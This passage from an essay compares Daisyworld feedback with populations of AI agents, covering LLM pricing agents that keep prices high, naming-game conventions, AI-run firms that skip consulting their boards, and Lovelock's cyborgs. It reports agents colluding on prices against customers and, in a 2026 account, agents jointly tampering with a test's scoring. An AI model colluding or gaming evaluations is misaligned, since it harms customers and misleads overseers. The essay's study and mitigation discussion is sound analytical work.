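| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices therefore survive a difference in the size of the models but not most other differences, and with five sellers they nearly disappear. Real markets often have more than two sellers with different software. Still, Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. This fits the laboratory results, though nobody forced a price cut at those stations to see whether prices recovered.

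Temperature determines which daisies spread, but in the experiments that disturbed a price, the price did not determine which agents stayed in use. The results of Bichler and colleagues hint at how it could. Their language-model agents earned more by undercutting slow learners that were still charging high prices. Against simple rules that always undercut, the agents did better by setting a high price for the rule to follow. If sellers kept switching to whichever agent earned most, high prices might favour agents that lower them and low prices might favour agents that raise them, as heat favours white daisies and cold favours black ones. This is a conjecture, and prices might just as easily swing back and forth.

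When two pricing algorithms do hold a price steady, the price suits sellers. Customers would prefer a lower price, but they affect it only by buying less as it rises, which limits how high sellers can profitably set it.

### Conventions that a minority can overturn

A population can also settle on a convention that no member chose for it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 language-model agents. In each turn, two agents were paired at random and each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both agents' scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five games. Its instructions did not mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. With all but the least advanced of the four models, the whole group was using a single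 letter by the fifteenth round.

In a version with only two names, an agent that matched in its first game repeated the name 99.4 per cent of the time, and an agent that failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A name that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches and pulls further ahead. This positive feedback stops only when everyone uses the same name. The convention then holds because an agent that strays from it fails to match.

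Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference in their first game. The bias came from how agents responded to a mixture of successes and failures, so testing one agent on its first turn would not reveal it.

Ashery and colleagues then disturbed settled groups by adding agents that always used the other name. The whole group switched only when there were enough of these committed agents. The required share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model, while experiments with people have put it at about 25 per cent. Committed agents exert constant pressure, so they resemble a brightening star more than a passing shock. Once a group has switched, every agent remembers only the new name and has no reason to go back, just as an overheated Daisyworld stays hot.

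In most real systems, agents do not all meet one another. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents on networks that limited who met whom. To make this feasible, they replaced live models with tables of how four models respond to each possible memory. On the most unequal network, where a few agents had many links and most had few, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they occupied the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they occupied the least-connected positions.

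The structure of the network could even determine which convention won. Passaro and colleagues took their pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, and one pair was "she" and "he". With the table for OpenAI's GPT-4o, "she" won at least 95 per cent of runs when every agent could meet every other. With the same agents, but each able to meet only four others, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

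Agents in these games gain from agreeing on a word, whichever word it is. Someone outside the game who cares which word they choose has no influence on the choice.

### What competition among AI systems might favour

In the naming games, as in the pricing experiments, agents change their behaviour but none spreads or disappears because of it. Some people fear that if AI systems did spread or disappear because of their behaviour, they would cause harm nobody intended. Suppose that AI runs most firms, and that firms that stop to consult their boards lose ground to firms that don't. Each AI might serve its own board as well as it could, given what its rivals were doing. But if production used up farmland or drinking water, every firm's owners would bear the loss, and no firm would gain an advantage by holding back.

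One objection is that AI systems, unlike microbes, can negotiate. If the owners could see the harm coming, their systems could agree on a limit. They would have to check on one another and penalise anyone who broke the agreement, and do so before the faster firms had taken over. Governments can negotiate over emissions and still face the same difficulty.

A weakening feedback could also cause harm. Firms and governments take notice of people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. AI systems that take over the work reduce that need, even if nobody decides that people should matter less.

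A more hopeful argument is that competition itself produces cooperation. A group whose members help one another can defeat rivals who fight among themselves, so habits that sustain cooperation should spread among AI systems as they did among people. This is more likely if the agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, and can punish cheaters. Competition can also preserve variety, because a strategy that becomes common gives others a reason to specialise in beating it.

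However, variety among competitors is weak evidence of how they affect their surroundings. Many kinds of plankton live in surface water that plankton have stripped of nutrients. Cooperation also mainly benefits those who take part in it. The algorithms in Calvano et al.'s experiments satisfied the conditions of the hopeful argument, because they had equal power, interacted repeatedly, remembered the last price and punished price cuts. They cooperated to keep prices high for their customers.

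### Lovelock's cyborgs

Lovelock expected AI to help regulate the Earth. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI systems would soon design and build successors thousands of times more intelligent than people. He called these successors cyborgs, though he expected them to be entirely electronic. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, he wrote that we need not fear them because "initially at least" they will need the organic world to keep the Earth cool as the sun heats it. He also thought they might see us as we see plants, and might exhibit collections of live humans.

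Lovelock's cyborgs would cool the planet on purpose, unlike the daisies in Daisyworld. He told Science Focus, in *James Lovelock*, that they would be obliged to join us in keeping the planet cool "in their own interests". If one method failed, they would presumably look for another. According to The Economist's review of his book, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he expected them to preserve organic life and also use other kinds of geoengineering.

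That expectation weakens his reassurance. The better the cyborgs become at cooling the planet by other means, the less they need forests or people. They would also choose the temperature that suits them, and Lovelock's argument works only if that temperature suits us too.

Lovelock also wrote about the cyborgs as if they were a single party. A cool planet would benefit all of them equally, so each would gain by leaving the work of cooling it to the others, like the microbes that stop making a useful gas. They might well solve this problem by making and enforcing an agreement, but a shared interest in a cool Earth would not be enough without one.

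### Aims, messages and redesign

Unlike daisies, AI systems can have aims, and some populations that seem to regulate an outcome may be carrying out a plan. The language-model pricing agents are hard to classify. Their instructions mention only profit, but many of their notes mention avoiding a price war, so a high price is closer to an aim for them than it was for the Q-learning algorithms.

Agents can also coordinate through messages. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026 many agents at OpenAI exchanged messages and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test, so they pursued the result jointly and it was not a by-product of separate projects.

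An experimenter could test whether regulation is planned or a by-product by cutting off the agents' messages. A plan that depended on them should fail, while the queue in the example would recover as before, because its agents never communicated. The test could miss some plans, since sellers with no other channel can still signal to one another through their prices.

Experimenters can return a population of AI systems to an earlier state, change one thing and run it again many times, which nobody can do with the Earth. Hermida and Okasha complained that we cannot tell from a single surviving biosphere whether a feedback helped it survive or it was lucky. Experimenters can tell the difference in a market of AI systems by rerunning it a thousand times with and without the feedback.

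People can also redesign AI systems and change every copy at once, instead of waiting for a useful mutation to spread. In the queue example, the operator could end the runaway growth by rejecting duplicate requests. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Under the wording that had produced the highest prices, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. Under the other wording, the average price was below the competitive price.

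Garra then tried three ways of lowering prices. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered them, but they stayed above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay if a regulator caught them brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. The two most effective changes came from outside the original pair of firms, which would have had little reason to make either one because the high prices were earning them money.
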